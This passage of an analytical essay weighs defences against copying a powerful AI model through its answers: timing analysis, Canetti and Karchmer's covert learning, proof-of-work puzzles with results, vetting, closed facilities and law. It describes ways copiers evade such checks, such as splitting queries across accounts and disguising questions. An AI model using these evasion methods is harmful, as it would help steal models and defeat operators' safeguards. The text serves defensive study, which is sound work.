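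The timing of requests can show that several accounts share software, but not why they share it, because an honest company that spreads its work over several accounts produces the same pattern as a copier. A copier can avoid this test by giving each copy of the program its own account, though this slows the campaign considerably if quotas are tight. If an oracle gave only a few answers a week, there would be too few requests to analyse.

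#### Questions that only look random

Cryptographers have shown that a learner can sometimes hide the purpose of its questions even from an observer who sees all of them. In the noisy parity puzzle, a learner can find the secret subset by asking about pairs of random strings that differ in one position. If it sends the two questions in each pair from different accounts, each account's questions look random. An operator who compares the accounts will still find the matching pairs.

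Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, prevent even this. They imagine a biologist who wants to learn which molecules bind to a protein but must run every experiment in public. Their method disguises the questions so that the biologist can still learn by combining the answers, while an observer with feasible computing power learns no more than from random examples. They prove this for parity rules and for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests. The proof assumes that it is infeasible to learn parity rules from random examples with noisy answers.

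Canetti and Karchmer point out that their method also exposes limits in current defences against model extraction. An operator that lets honest customers ask random-looking questions can't identify an attacker's disguised questions by inspecting them, unless it can solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to an oracle, whose customers would ask about bridges and drugs in ordinary language. An operator could refuse to answer questions about random strings. But the theorem still suggests that screening questions may not stop a copier. A student may be able to learn the skill from the answers to ordinary questions, which would leave the operator nothing unusual to detect. If the student needs answers to specially chosen questions, the copier may be able to disguise them, though nobody has shown how to do this for a skill like engineering.

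### Raising the cost of each answer

An operator that can't identify copiers could make large collections of answers take too much computation to gather. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which users must solve a puzzle before they can read an answer. The user must find a string that, when joined to one from the server and put through a standard scrambling function, produces a binary number starting with k zeros. This takes 2^k attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work, but the server can check a solution immediately.

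The difficulty of the puzzles depends on how much the user's questions have revealed so far. To estimate this, Dziedzic and colleagues train a group of models on separate parts of the original training data and have them vote on each question. An answer reveals more when the models disagree on it. The puzzles become harder as a user's total rises above a typical customer's.

They tested the method on copiers of several image classifiers. These are some of the results for handwritten digits:

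| Who is asking | Questions | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical customer | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| Copier with images of digits | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |
| Copier with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
| Copier with artificial images | 2 million | 4.0 hours | 76.9 hours | 95.2% |

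The puzzles made the copier that sent unrelated photographs wait almost 300 times as long. But the copier that sent ordinary images of digits took only 14% longer and made the best copy. An oracle's imitator would be in the second copier's position, because someone who wants to copy skill at designing turbine blades can ask for turbine blade designs, as honest customers do.

Copiers could also keep each account's total low by using many accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty separately for each question, so that splitting questions among accounts would give no advantage, but they leave this for future work. Making the answers less reliable wouldn't make copying much harder either. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that, for classifiers a copier can learn efficiently by choosing its questions, random errors in the answers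 increase the number of questions needed only by a logarithmic factor.

A high price would be a stronger barrier. If each answer cost $10,000, a hospital could afford the formula of one antibiotic, while 800,000 answers would cost $8 billion. But 1,000 answers would cost only $10 million, which a large AI company could easily pay. A copier could even cover the cost by reselling the oracle's answers to its own customers.

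### Vetted users and closed facilities

An operator could admit only organisations it has investigated, and hold them to a contract. With a hundred customers instead of a million, it could learn what each one does, ask why an engineering firm needs 500 similar designs, and inspect how the firm stores them. Investigating customers before admitting them would largely prevent copiers from opening false accounts in bulk. The remaining risks are that an employee sells the answers, a hacker steals them, or a customer uses them to train its own model.

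Anthropic says that all the distillation attacks it disrupted between February and September targeted publicly available models, and that it saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which aren't public. This is weak evidence that restricting access works, because Anthropic can report only the attempts it notices, and a customer who quietly passes on saved answers makes no suspicious requests. The copiers also had good alternatives. Zhipu, for example, turned to Opus 4.6 and another company's model when Fable's safeguards got in its way. An oracle far ahead of every other system would have no substitute, so copiers would have much more reason to try to get past the vetting.

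The operator could go further and keep the deliverables in a closed facility, where customers can use them but not take them away. This works best when the customer mainly needs a yes-or-no answer. For example, mathematicians could have a long Lean proof checked there and leave knowing only that the conjecture is true. That would release one bit instead of millions, but the mathematicians would learn nothing from the proof and would have to trust the facility's computers.

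Many other deliverables can't serve their purpose if they are kept inside. Patients have to take the drug, and anyone with a pill can analyse it. The operator could run a program on its own servers and show customers only the results, but a copier could train an imitator on those results. If the oracle wrote a program that predicts how proteins fold, a copier could query the program instead of the oracle, and a fixed program would be easier to copy than the oracle.

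### Terms of service and the law

AI companies' terms of service already forbid using their models' answers to train competing models. *DistillGuard* (2026) points out that such terms are hard to enforce because a copier's requests look the same as legitimate ones. Terms are more useful with vetted customers, whom the operator can identify and sue, but they don't bind someone who finds the answers in a patent.

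Governments could also penalize copying. Michael Kratsios's White House memorandum of April 2026 commits the government to sharing intelligence with US AI companies and exploring ways to hold those who copy their models accountable, according to The Next Web. The memorandum states policy but creates no binding rules. The policy institute IAPS argues in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the memorandum needs specific accountability mechanisms and should address copiers' access to advanced chips.

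A bill that a House committee advanced the day before the memorandum came out would go further. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. The sanctions might deter companies that want to do business in the United States. However, they would normally come only after a copier had collected the answers, and they cannot remove an ability that a model has already learned.

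### Three designs compared

The table compares three ways of running an oracle. All the quantities in it are assumptions, chosen to show the scale of the differences:

- A full answer contains 3,000 bits that the public doesn't already have, as a program of 3,000 tokens would at one bit per token.
- On the public service, a copier controls 1,000 accounts with 50 answers a day each.
- The vetted service has 100 organisations with 1,000 answers a year each, and five of them leak everything they receive.
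- The third oracle gives 36 answers a year, all of which eventually become public.

| Design | Answers per year | Likely leakage to one copier per year | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service with quotas | 18.25 million to the copier's accounts alone | 18.25 million answers, or 55 billion bits | Little, except for heavy users |
| Vetted users | 100,000 | 5,000 answers, or 15 million bits | Moderate: most people and small firms have no direct access |
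| A few dozen answers | 36 | 36 answers, or 108,000 bits; only 360 bits if each is a choice among 1,024 items | Very large: the oracle can work only on a few major problems, and with lists it can't invent anything |

The public service gives a copier more than twenty times as many examples as DeepSeek's student models had. The vetted service gives far fewer than DeepSeek's students had, but still five times as many as s1 used. Vetting might therefore keep a copier from teaching its model an entirely new skill while still letting it draw out a skill the model already has.

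Even the third design isn't safe for ever. If a student lacks a million bits of the oracle's skill, the counting bound rules out an exact copy for about nine years when the oracle gives full answers. If the student lacks only 10,000 bits, full answers could supply that minimum within the first year, whereas choices from a list would take about 28 years. Real students would probably need much more than the minimum, but the operator wouldn't know how much more, or how many bits the best student still lacked.
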